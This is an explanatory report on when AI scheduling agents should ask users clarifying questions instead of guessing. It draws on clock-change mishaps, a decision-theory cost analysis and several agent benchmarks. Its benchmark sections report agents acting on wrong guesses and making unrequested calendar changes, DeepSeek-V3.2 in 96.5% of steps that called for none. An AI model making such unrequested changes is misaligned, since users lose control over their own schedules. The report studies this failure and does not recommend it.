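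Each missed hospital appointment costs less, but there are many of them. *Missed medical appointments during shifts to and from daylight saving time* (Ellis, Luther and Jenkins, 2017) cites an estimate that cutting the share of missed appointments by 1.2 percentage points could save £60 million a year.

### Lebanon's two times

Lebanon was due to put its clocks forward on the night of 25 March 2023. Two days before, the government postponed the change until the end of Ramadan, about a month later. Some institutions followed the decision, but others refused, including the Maronite Church, the country's largest church. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Two-timing in Lebanon* (2023), people had to juggle work and school on two different times. The government reversed its decision on Monday 27 March, and the official clocks went forward on the night of 29 March.

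For those few days, "3 p.m. in Beirut" could mean either of two moments, even to someone who knew the official rules. Software couldn't determine which one was meant, because that depended on which time each school or employer had chosen. L'Orient Today's *The daylight saving debacle* (2023) reports that the state mobile phone companies told customers to adjust their clocks by hand, and that the national airline changed its flight times and then changed them back.

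L'Orient Today also interviewed people affected by the confusion. A legal consultant in Beirut missed a noon meeting with colleagues in Berlin. Beirut is normally an hour ahead, but Germany had moved its clocks and Lebanon's official time had not changed, so the two cities had the same time and the meeting was at 11 in Beirut. An engineering student missed an exam because he assumed his university would follow the government. A waiter was an hour late on two days and lost wages and tips. A business coach who had switched to summer time waited an hour for a tennis teacher who had not.

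All four were off by an hour, but the consequences ranged from a wait to a missed exam. The university promised retests, while the waiter had no such remedy. These individual accounts don't show how many people missed something or what it cost the country.

### Clock changes in North America

In 2007 the United States started daylight saving time on 11 March instead of 1 April, and ended it on 4 November instead of 28 October. A calendar that still used the old rules could show events an hour out for four weeks of the year. Updating the rules wasn't always enough, because some programs had already converted people's appointments to UTC using the old rules.

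Western Canada had the same difficulty in 2026. CP24's *B.C.'s new time zone could cause confusion, from calendars to medical appointments* (2026) reported experts' warnings of missed surgeries, late deliveries and muddled meetings. Google said that some calendar events might appear an hour late. Two universities warned staff that meetings could show the wrong time, especially those booked before the calendar updates. The article came out the day before the change, so these were predictions rather than records of harm.

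The Angus Reid Institute, a Canadian polling organization, surveyed people in British Columbia, Alberta and Manitoba after the change. Of those who reported difficulties, 42% had devices that failed to adjust and 27% had trouble with calendars and meetings, according to ChrisD.ca's *Majority of Manitobans Support End to Seasonal Time Changes* (2026). In British Columbia, 59% of people had some difficulty, according to Ali's *How some B.C. residents feel about permanent DST amid tech issues*. If the 27% figure holds for that province, about 16% of all British Columbians (27% of 59%) had trouble with calendars or meetings.

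This estimate is uncertain because news reports disagree about what the percentages measure. *Survey Finds Most Western Canadians Agree With Ending Twice-Yearly Time Changes* (Strickland, 2026) gives the 42% as a share of everyone asked and applies it to devices and calendars together. Either way, the figures count annoyances, so someone who corrected a wrong entry in ten seconds would count the same as someone who missed an operation.

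Ellis, Luther and Jenkins analysed Scottish hospital records of about two million outpatient appointments in the weeks around clock changes from 2005 to 2010. Patients missed 9.57% of appointments in the week before the clocks went forward and 10.01% in the week after. In autumn, the share fell from 10.18% before the change to 9.79% after it. The cause is uncertain, but forgotten clock changes could explain this pattern, since patients who forgot would arrive an hour late in spring and an hour early in autumn.

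But Ellis and colleagues suspect that lost sleep caused the rise, and the timing gives some reason to doubt that confusion about the time did. In spring, the share was still 10.26% a week later, when most people would have corrected their clocks. The earlier *Missed appointments at hospital outpatient clinics in Scotland* (2012) found a reliable spring increase only on the Thursday, four days after the change. The records can't separate the causes, so attributing the whole rise of 0.44 percentage points to clock errors would overstate their harm.

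### Errors by AI agents

The evidence on AI scheduling agents is anecdotal. In *AI Agent "Create Event" tool not responding properly*, a user in Melbourne describes building an agent and asking it to reserve 1 to 4 p.m. on 9 March 2026. The agent created an event with the right name but set it for 9:26 p.m., then sent a link to it. Confusion between time zones can't explain the 26 minutes, because modern time zones differ by multiples of 15 minutes. The agent may have left out the start time or formatted it incorrectly, and the calendar tool may have filled in a different one.

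In the forum thread *Claude - Feeling Like Things Are So Close, Yet So Far Away*, a user describes asking Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 what was left in their calendar that day. The answer omitted some events and gave wrong times for others, including listing an event of an hour and three quarters as an hour long. The user noticed because they could check the answer against the calendar. Claude then attributed the errors to its UTC conversion and subtraction, but a model's explanation of its mistake isn't proof of the cause.

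The instruction was clear enough in both cases, so asking the user would not have helped. Both users caught the mistake, and neither reported missing an event. Mistakes that users don't catch are less likely to appear on forums, because a user who arrives on the wrong day may blame their own memory or the other person.

### Interrupting the user

A question such as "The 11th or the 18th?" takes a few seconds to answer, but it may also break the user's concentration. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke interrupted people who were dealing with emails in a laboratory. Interrupted participants finished the emails sooner than uninterrupted ones, with no loss of quality, but they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort.

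A question is also harder for the user to answer when it arrives late. If the agent asks within seconds of the instruction, the user is still thinking about the call, but if it first spends forty minutes comparing calendars, the user has to leave other work and remember what they wanted.

A late question may also be less useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 agent tasks with something missing from the instructions and supplied the missing information at different points. They gave each model three attempts and counted a success if at least one worked. On tasks that involved using various software tools, the success rates were:

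| When the agent got the information | Unclear goal | Unspecified data source |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The choice of Friday for the London call is more like an unclear goal, because the search for a free hour and the invitation both depend on it. The agent should therefore settle the date first. The groups behind these figures were small, with as few as five combinations of task and model. The pattern also doesn't hold for everything an agent might ask about. On programming tasks with a missing rule or limit, supplying it 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%.

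Gulati and colleagues supplied the answers automatically, so their experiment measures how much an answer helps the agent, but not how much the question burdens a person.

### Waiting for an answer

Users are often away when an agent's question arrives. Suppose a user says, "Get me the dentist's next free slot on Tuesday", and boards a six-hour flight. The dentist has one slot left this Tuesday and several the Tuesday after. If the agent asks which Tuesday the user meant, someone else may take this week's slot before the user lands and can answer, and that may be the slot the user wanted.

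The harm from waiting for an answer depends on what can change in the meantime. A six-hour delay doesn't affect a reminder for next month, but it could lose the user a restaurant table, a cheap fare or an hour when five busy people are all free. An agent can sometimes avoid the loss by holding the slot while it waits, but not every dentist or restaurant accepts provisional bookings, and a hold keeps other people from using the time.

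### Approving without reading

Approval cards take less effort than questions, partly because people can approve them without reading them. In *Android Permissions*, Felt and colleagues (2012) studied the screens that Android users saw before installing an app, which listed what the app could do. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each study, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Of those surveyed, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

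Suppose people read only 17% of calendar approval cards, the same rate as for app permissions. Going by YouGov's survey, an agent that always took "next weekend" to mean the coming one would be wrong for about 29% of British users. If users caught every mistake on the cards they read, about 24% of "next weekend" bookings would still be wrong. The true figure could be much lower, because people may pay more attention to their own calendars than to an app's permissions.

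The Android studies show inattention, but they can't show that habit caused it, because they didn't follow the same people over repeated prompts. Still, someone who has approved fifty correct bookings will probably look less carefully at the next one, so needless prompts would make the useful ones less effective. A question that offers two dates is harder to answer carelessly than a card with an "Allow" button, because the user has to choose a date.

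## When is it better to ask than to guess?

The agent has to compare the inconvenience of asking with the likely harm from a wrong guess. A calendar assistant was already making this comparison in 1999.

### LookOut's two thresholds

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that made appointments from email. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to look at their calendar or schedule something. It used a text classifier trained on about 500 calendar-related messages and 500 others. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened a filled-in appointment for them to check and save.

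To decide where to switch from one to the next, Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The numbers in this table are only an illustration:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility of each option is the average of its two numbers, weighted by p and 1 − p:

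- Act: 1.0p + 0.2(1 − p)
- Ask: 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p)
- Do nothing: 0.4p + 1.0(1 − p)

Asking and doing nothing are equally good when 0.5p = 0.2(1 − p), which gives p = 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Acting and asking are equally good when 0.1p = 0.6(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 29%, ask between 29% and 86%, and act above 86%.

Both thresholds have the form a/(a + b), where a is the advantage of the more cautious option if the user doesn't want an appointment, and b is the advantage of the bolder option if they do.

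The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on other work. If its utility drops from 0.2 to 0, the threshold for acting rises to 89%. Failing to help when help is needed is worse for a user in a hurry. If the utility of doing nothing then drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold for asking falls to 20%. If questions were so irritating that the utilities of asking were only 0.7 and 0.6, the two thresholds would meet at 57%, and LookOut would never gain anything by asking. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

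Horvitz describes the design and some measurements of timing, but doesn't report how often LookOut made the right choice.

LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment at all. When a user has just given a calendar agent an instruction, that is usually clear, and the uncertainty is about which date the user meant. LookOut handled dates in a later step, counting from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. If it couldn't identify a day and time with confidence, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and let the user choose.

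Horvitz's principle is that a program in doubt should do less, but do it correctly. Showing a whole week does this by bringing the user close to the right place without committing anyone to anything. It worked because the user was sitting in front of Outlook. Someone who texts an instruction to an agent from a train may not look at a calendar view, but the agent can still do less than they asked, for example by drafting an invitation without sending it.

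### A rule for two readings

Suppose an instruction has two possible readings, and the agent gives the likelier one a probability of p. A wrong guess costs L and a question costs c, both in minutes of people's time. If the agent guesses silently, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks and gets the right answer, the cost is c. It should therefore ask when

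(1 − p)L > c

or, put another way, when p is below 1 − c/L.

How confident an agent should be before it acts without asking depends on the instruction. If a wrong meeting wastes 60 minutes and a question takes one, the agent should ask unless it is more than 98.3% sure. If a wrong reminder wastes only two minutes, the threshold is 50%. The more likely of two readings always has a probability of at least 50%, so the agent should never ask about that reminder. In general, when there are two readings, a question isn't worth asking if it takes more than half the time a wrong guess would waste.

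The rule assumes that a mistake costs the same in either direction. Often it doesn't, and then the likelier reading may be the wrong one to choose. Suppose a 25-year-old is moving house and says, "Remind me to pack next weekend." By the calculation from YouGov's survey, there is only a 38% chance that they mean the coming weekend. But if a reminder a week early wastes one minute and a reminder a week late costs an hour, the expected costs are:

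- Coming weekend: 0.62 × 1 = 0.62 minutes
- Following weekend: 0.38 × 60 = 22.8 minutes

The agent should set the reminder for the coming weekend, even though the user probably means the other one. It shouldn't ask, because asking would take a full minute.

### Acting and stating the assumption

An agent can also act on its best guess and tell the user what it assumed. The user spends r minutes reading the message. If the guess is wrong, they catch the error with probability d and correct it at a cost of k. Otherwise they suffer the full loss. The expected cost is

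r + (1 − p)(1 − d)L + (1 − p)dk

Take a user who asks for something "next weekend" and an agent that assumes the coming one, with p = 0.71, the figure for British adults in YouGov's survey. Suppose that a question costs a minute (c = 1), that the message takes 12 seconds to read (r = 0.2) and that users catch 80% of errors (d = 0.8). The costs for a meeting and a reminder might then look like this:

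| Minutes | Meeting | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the guess is wrong and nobody catches it (L) | 60 | 2 |
| Cost of correcting it (k) | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Expected cost of guessing silently** | 17.4 | 0.58 |
| **Expected cost of acting and stating the assumption** | 4.1 | 0.43 |
| **Expected cost of asking** | 1 | 1 |

Stating the assumption prevents about three quarters of the harm from guessing the meeting time, but asking is still much better. For the reminder, stating the assumption is the best option and asking is the worst.

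The same figures give the confidence levels at which the agent's best choice changes. Stating the assumption beats a silent guess when r is less than (1 − p)d(L − k). For the meeting, the agent should ask when it is less than 94% sure, state its assumption between 94% and 99.6%, and book silently above that. For the reminder, it should state its assumption below 83%, book silently above that, and never ask.

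For the meeting, the result depends heavily on how many errors users catch. If they caught only 17%, the share of people who paid attention to the permission screens in the Android studies, stating the assumption would lose 14.7 minutes, nearly as much as guessing. If they caught every error, it would lose 0.8 minutes, slightly less than asking. Stating the assumption is better than asking only if users catch at least about 99% of errors.

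### What a question is worth

Many instructions have more than two readings, and an agent may have several questions to choose from. A general way to compare the questions is by their value of information, which measures how much the user's answer is expected to improve the agent's choice. Decision theorists developed this idea in the 1960s, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned it into a method for language models.

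Let θ stand for something the user might mean, and b(θ) for the probability the agent gives it. U(θ, a) is how good action a would be if the user meant θ. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

V(b) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ b(θ)U(θ, a)

After a question q, the user gives some answer y, and the agent revises its probabilities to b_y. The value of the question is the expected improvement:

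VoI(q) = Σ p(y)V(b_y) − V(b)

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each question, then asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero. It repeats this after every answer and acts once no remaining question has a result above zero.

When an instruction has two readings and the agent's only alternative to asking is to guess silently, this gives the same rule as before. Acting now has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, which a correct answer removes, so the question is worth (1 − p)L. The question is worth less if the agent can also act and state its assumption. In the meeting example, it then saves 4.1 minutes instead of 17.4, which is still well above the time the question takes.

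The method becomes more useful with an instruction like "Set up a call with London next Friday at 3." Suppose the agent thinks it 60% likely that the user means the 11th and 40% the 18th. Suppose it also thinks it 80% likely that "3" is New York time and 20% London time, whichever Friday it is. If any mistake costs 60 minutes and the agent guesses silently, the figures are:

| What the agent knows | Chance that its best guess is right | Expected loss |
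|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 48% | 31.2 minutes |
| Which Friday | 80% | 12 minutes |
| Whose 3 o'clock | 60% | 24 minutes |
| Both | 100% | 0 |

Asking about the Friday is worth 19.2 minutes (31.2 − 12) and asking about the time zone is worth 7.2 (31.2 − 24), so the agent should ask about the Friday first. Once the agent knows which Friday is meant, the time zone question is worth 12 minutes, because getting the hour right only helps if the day is also right. Each question takes a minute, so both are worth asking, and the agent could combine them in one message.

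The time zone question became more valuable because settling one detail helps little when another may still be wrong. Dong and colleagues' method assesses each question without accounting for any that might follow, so it can undervalue questions that help mainly in combination.

### How well the method worked

In Dong and colleagues' method, a language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, predicts how the user would answer a question in each case, and re-estimates the probabilities after each possible answer. To keep this manageable, the method uses only questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.

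They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025, on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals someone has in mind, with a reward of 1
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, with a reward of 10
- choosing which of three flights a user would prefer, given five of their earlier choices
- shopping online with details such as size and color missing from the request

The study compared the value-of-information method with agents that never asked, always asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when they knew enough, or asked until their stated confidence reached a threshold. It used the best of several settings for the fixed number and the threshold. It reports that the value-of-information method matched or beat the best of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

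The flight task is the closest to booking a meeting. With GPT-4.1 and a small penalty per question, the method asked 1.5 questions on average and earned a reward of 0.36. An agent that always asked four questions earned the same reward, and one that never asked earned 0.17. An agent told to ask when necessary asked about one question for every two tasks and earned 0.20, only slightly more than the agent that never asked.

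Two of the games show why a fixed confidence threshold does badly. In an animal game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions with the correct answer, an alpaca, at 55% confidence. An agent with a 90% threshold would have continued to question 17 and given the same answer. In a diagnosis game with the same penalty per question, the 90% threshold would have stopped the agent after nine questions, when the leading diagnosis was still wrong. The value-of-information method kept asking because ten times as much was at stake.

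The count of 18 slightly overstates the overall result. Dong and colleagues don't list the 20 conditions, and their tables show a rival method ahead in five comparisons. Some of these gaps are tiny, such as 0.51 against 0.50 in the shopping task. But when each question carried a large penalty, Gemini asked too many. At the highest penalty in the animal and disease games, the method scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. A calendar agent with the same fault would ask people too many questions when they were busiest.

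The competing methods also had an advantage, because they were compared at their best settings, which nobody could know beforehand. This method comes close to them without any tuning, which makes it useful. Someone still has to decide how much a right answer is worth and how much to penalize a question. The rules of a game provide the reward, but a calendar agent has to estimate how much harm a missed call would do.

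### When the estimates are wrong

The calculation needs a realistic p. An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the readings it gives 70% confidence are correct. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases. They could only check how often the top guess was right, because they had no true probabilities to compare with the full set of estimates.

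Overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence when a mistake would be serious. Suppose the agent in the meeting example has a 71% chance of being right but estimates it at 95%. It will state its assumption, which takes 4.1 minutes on average, instead of asking, which takes one. If it estimates the chance at 99.9%, it will book silently, which loses 17.4 minutes on average. An agent that has a 99% chance of being right but estimates it at 71% will ask a needless question, which wastes about 40 seconds compared with stating the assumption.

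An agent could improve its calibration by recording how often it interprets ambiguous times correctly. However, it finds out whether it was right only if it asks or somebody corrects it. If it treats every uncorrected booking as correct, it will miss the errors nobody reported and become too confident.

A probability that is right on average can also be wrong for a particular person. The 71% applies to all British adults, but among those under 30 it is 38%. If an agent silently assumes the coming weekend for a 25-year-old's meeting, the expected loss is 37 minutes, not 17. An agent that asks does equally well whichever figure applies.

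The loss L is harder to estimate than p, since the agent rarely has information about what depends on a meeting, but a rough estimate is often enough. With the other meeting figures unchanged, asking is better than stating the assumption whenever the loss from a wrong booking exceeds about six minutes, so estimates of 30 and 300 minutes lead to the same choice.

The agent needs to estimate the average loss from a wrong guess, which can be far above the typical loss. If nine missed calls in ten waste ten minutes and the tenth wastes 500, the average is 59 minutes. An agent that assumed the usual ten minutes would guess too often. The estimate should also include the guests' time, even though only the user answers the agent's question.

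The burden of answering a question also varies. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same penalty, c, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. A user who has already answered six questions that morning will probably find the seventh more annoying than the first, so the agent should raise c as the day goes on, or hold questions that can wait and ask them together.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the user answers correctly, and Dong and colleagues report no test with users who don't. If the user gives a wrong answer with probability e, the expected loss from asking is c + eL. For the meeting, an error rate of 5% raises this loss from one minute to four, about the same as for stating the assumption. Users may well answer wrongly if the question repeats the ambiguous phrase, such as "Do you mean this weekend or next weekend?" The agent should give dates instead, as in "The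 12th and 13th, or the 19th and 20th?"

Confirming the full date and time is worthwhile even after the user has answered. With the same 5% error rate, and assuming that users catch mistakes in a confirmation as often as in any other message, this reduces the expected time lost from 4 minutes to about 1.9. The confirmation also helps when the agent understood the answer but entered the wrong date.

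### When no question is needed

Sometimes the context makes one reading so likely that a question isn't worth the user's time. How likely it has to be depends on how much time a wrong guess would waste. In the earlier example of a user who would be abroad for the coming weekend, the chance that they meant that weekend for their house move fell to 21%. If a mistake wasted 60 minutes, the user would still lose about 13 minutes on average when the agent guessed without asking. If an email from the removal company confirmed Saturday the 19th, the agent wouldn't need to ask.

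The agent also doesn't need to ask if every reading leads to the same action, however uncertain it is about which one the user meant. Suppose a user asks on Tuesday 8 December, "Am I free next Friday at 3?" If they are free at 3 on both 11 and 18 December, in either time zone they might mean, the agent can say so without asking which Friday they meant. Or suppose the user is on leave from 10 to 22 December and asks the agent to decline any meetings "next weekend". The agent can cover both possible weekends by declining every meeting during the leave, provided the user wants to miss them all anyway.

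The value of information is zero if no possible answer would change the agent's action, even when two readings are equally likely. An agent that asks whenever it is uncertain would ask too often in these cases, because it considers how likely each reading is but not whether the answer would affect what it does.

### What the developers' rules say about asking

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models must understand people's intentions as well as interpret their specific instructions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), summarizes the guidance on unclear requests. If a request is ambiguous, GPT should cover every possibility where it can. It should check with users when it expects that they might not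 endorse their request on reflection, or when a new opportunity has come up that they might want. It should also seek clarification as needed, or offer a safer alternative.

If a user asks "Am I free next Friday?", answering for both possible dates works well. Sending invitations for both works less well, because guests would receive two. In that case, the agent has to ask which date the user means, or do something safer, such as placing provisional holds on both dates.

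The revised Spec also has a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on using conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that models should not overgeneralize from a user's history or let it override the details of a request. If a user who has always given times in London time writes "3 my time" today, the agent should follow today's message.

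Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec were more explicit about when to ask. In February 2025, stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions "when appropriate" was a guideline, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are the weakest kind of default in the Spec, and context can override them. In the version it published that October, OpenAI (2025) connected questions to risk. It told the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions as appropriate. Its example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and finds that the assistant has deleted all the files.

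This is close to the value-of-information rule, under which a question is useful only if the right action depends on the answer. But "as appropriate" leaves the model to decide how much doubt or harm justifies a question. One way to decide is to compare the harm of a wrong guess with the inconvenience of asking.

Anthropic's counterpart is Claude's constitution. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. An agent following rules might check whether a condition for asking is met, such as an action having side effects, while one guided by character might consider what a thoughtful assistant would do for this user. The difference may matter little for the London call, because a thoughtful assistant would also avoid sending invitations for a date it was unsure of, and OpenAI's rules also leave a good deal to judgment.

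Neither approach guarantees the intended behavior. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI says the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### The case for acting first

People use agents to save effort, but almost every instruction leaves something out. A request for a call doesn't specify the title, length, reminder or video link, and answering a question about each would take longer than filling in the form by hand. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* (March 2026) says the company expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

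A finished entry can also reveal mistakes that the agent didn't anticipate. An agent that asks "The 11th or the 18th?" has noticed one ambiguity, but it may have missed that the user knows two people in London, and a question about the date won't reveal this. If the user sees a draft with the date, time, length and guest list, they can spot the wrong name. The formulas above leave out this benefit because they include only the readings that the agent has thought of.

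Acting first is also attractive when the user is slow to reply. If waiting for an answer brings a 30% chance of losing a slot worth 60 minutes, the expected loss from asking about the meeting rises from 1 minute to 19, which is more than the 17.4 minutes for a silent guess. Booking the more likely slot and stating the assumption would lose only 4.1 minutes, provided the user can still easily correct the booking when they read the message.

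That condition limits the argument, because it often fails once guests have accepted or if the booking carries a cancellation fee.

An agent can therefore decide whether to ask or guess at each step of a task. For the London call, it can hold time on both Fridays and draft the invitation without asking, then show the user the draft when it asks which Friday they meant.

The agent also needs a plan in case the user doesn't answer. LookOut waited for a while, longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That was reasonable for an unrequested offer of help, but a user who asked for a call still expects one. The agent's question could include what it will do by default and when: "If I don't hear from you by 5, I'll invite them for the 18th." This suits a call that is easy to move. If the user can't change the appointment later, the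 agent shouldn't treat silence as agreement and should try another way to reach them.

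## Do current agents ask when they should?

An agent should ask when guessing would probably cause more trouble than asking. Researchers have tested how well agents make that choice in simulated phones and cars, on office and programming tasks, and in online research. Some of the tests involve a calendar, but their published examples don't depend on interpreting phrases like "next Friday", so much of the evidence applies to scheduling only by analogy.

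### Tests that include a calendar

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to everyday scheduling. Agents work in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including a calendar, email and contacts. In 160 of the tasks, the request is impossible, contradictory or open to several readings. One user asks for an hour of yoga at 6 p.m. each day from 16 to 21 October 2024 and adds, "Ask me in case there are conflicts." The agent should carry out whatever is clear and then report the problem.

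A program compares the changes the agent makes with the correct ones, so an agent can also fail through an ordinary slip. Scores on clear tasks with many steps give a rough idea of how common such slips are:

| Model | Clear tasks | Ambiguous or impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 69.2% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5, least reasoning | 31.9% | 20.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 62.1% | 27.3% |
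| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 18.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.1% | 1.7% |

Claude 4 Sonnet completed most of the clear tasks but only about a quarter of the ambiguous ones, so careless mistakes probably don't explain its failures. According to Froger and colleagues, models tend to carry out the first approach that seems valid. GPT-5 did much better when it reasoned for longer, but it also became slower, and at its highest reasoning setting it completed none of the tasks that required an action within a few minutes.

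The prompts in these tasks tell the agent to report ambiguities, because users differ in how often they want to hear about them. This makes the tasks easier than real ones in one respect, and it means the scores measure whether an agent can spot an ambiguity but not whether it would mention one without being told to. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

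*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests whether an agent asks the user about an ambiguous request or acts without asking. The agent is an in-car assistant with 58 tools for navigation, email, the calendar and the car's controls. A language model plays the driver, whose intention is hidden from the agent. Fifty of the tasks contain an ambiguity. For example, the driver may want to go to Paris when there are several routes. If the agent can find a saved preference for the fastest route, it should use that, and otherwise it has to ask. It fails if it acts on a wrong guess or asks about something it could have looked up.

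Each agent attempted every task three times:

| Model | Ambiguous tasks, average | Solved at least once | Solved every time | Clear tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 68% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 70% | 42% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56% | 66% | 38% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 68% | 36% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 50% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 46% | 22% | 57% |

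On 32% of the ambiguous tasks, GPT-5 was right on some attempts and wrong on others. If a calendar agent sometimes asks what "next Friday" means and sometimes guesses, the user can't learn when to check its work.

The differences between the leading models are small, since two percentage points equal one task. The simulated user also made mistakes. In a separate check of five attempts per task, these mistakes were the only reason GPT-5 failed to solve four of the fifty ambiguous tasks every time.

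Kirmayr and colleagues attribute about 90% of the GPT-5 failures they examined on these tasks to acting too early. This includes asking the driver a question before checking the available records, so the figure combines guessing with over-asking. The agent was supposed to look things up first and ask only if that failed, which is also the right order for most calendar requests.

A third test, *PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026), had agents read a user's chats and keep the user's timetable up to date without instructions. The agent can add, change or delete events, but it can't ask questions. In one chat, Chloe suggests a book club meeting at a café on Friday but doesn't give a time. GPT-5.1 didn't add the event. *PROEVENT* reports that models fail to add events that have a date but no time, though it gives only an example and no rate. The agent could have added an all-day entry, which would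 at least have stopped the user from promising Friday to someone else.

Models also acted when they shouldn't have. GPT-5.1 changed the timetable in 24.0% of the steps that called for no change, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 96.5%. People doing the same task never did. Prompting DeepSeek-V3.2 to consider first whether to respond at all lowered its rate, but the paper gives the new rate as 26.5% in one place and 40.8% in another. GPT-5.1 kept the timetable fully correct throughout 26.7% of conversations, compared with 90.5% for people.

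### How much an answer helps

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what agents gain by asking. They took tasks from three existing benchmarks and had a language model delete one or two details from each, such as which file to use. Agents then tried the shortened versions without help. They always failed on 121 of the 285 versions in the final set, and their results varied on 94. They always succeeded on the other 70, which means they could infer the missing detail.

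The researchers then gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. This user knew the missing details and told the agent to use its own judgment about everything else. The table gives the share of versions that each model solved at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Tool-use tasks: runs with a question | Tool-use tasks: success without and with the user | Programming tasks: runs with a question | Programming tasks: success without and with the user |
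|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47%, 78% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 percentage points by asking, while the other three models seldom asked and gained little. Those three may have relied on finding the missing details in the code. A calendar agent can search the user's mail in the same way, but there is often no record of which Friday the user meant.

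Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on one kind of task and 11% on another, so how often a model asks in one field is a poor guide to how often it will ask in another. The third benchmark simulates office work and is perhaps the closest of the three to scheduling. The models asked in 18% to 87% of runs on it, and success rose by only 4 to 7 points. Even with complete instructions, they solved only 54% to 69% of these tasks, so getting an answer often wasn't enough for them to succeed.

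### Missing details and double meanings

Pu and colleagues studied missing information rather than phrases with two possible meanings, such as "next Friday". An agent may not notice that such a phrase needs clarifying.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two conditions directly in *AM-BENCH*. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or writing a sales report, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or a restriction is ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for a suitable summary, or the user names the file without saying what to do with it. Five models, including GPT-5.6, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

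| Problem with the instruction | Runs with a question | Success | Estimated success if the questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous restriction | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing restriction | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

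With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the last column by giving each run with a question the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the instructions. These estimates may be too high, because they assume that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then does as well as if it had known from the start.

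The agents asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one. Pu and colleagues similarly found that agents often made confident but wrong assumptions when the researchers replaced a detail with vague words such as "the file" instead of deleting it. Calendar agents may well ask about a missing time more readily than about "next Friday", but neither experiment tested this.

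The 0% success rate for restrictions is partly a result of grading agents by rules they couldn't see, since an agent has little reason to ask about a restriction the user never mentions. The calendar equivalent would be a user who never books calls before 10 but hasn't told the agent. Few people would want to be asked about every such possibility, so it makes more sense to store the preference once.

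### Danger doesn't prompt questions

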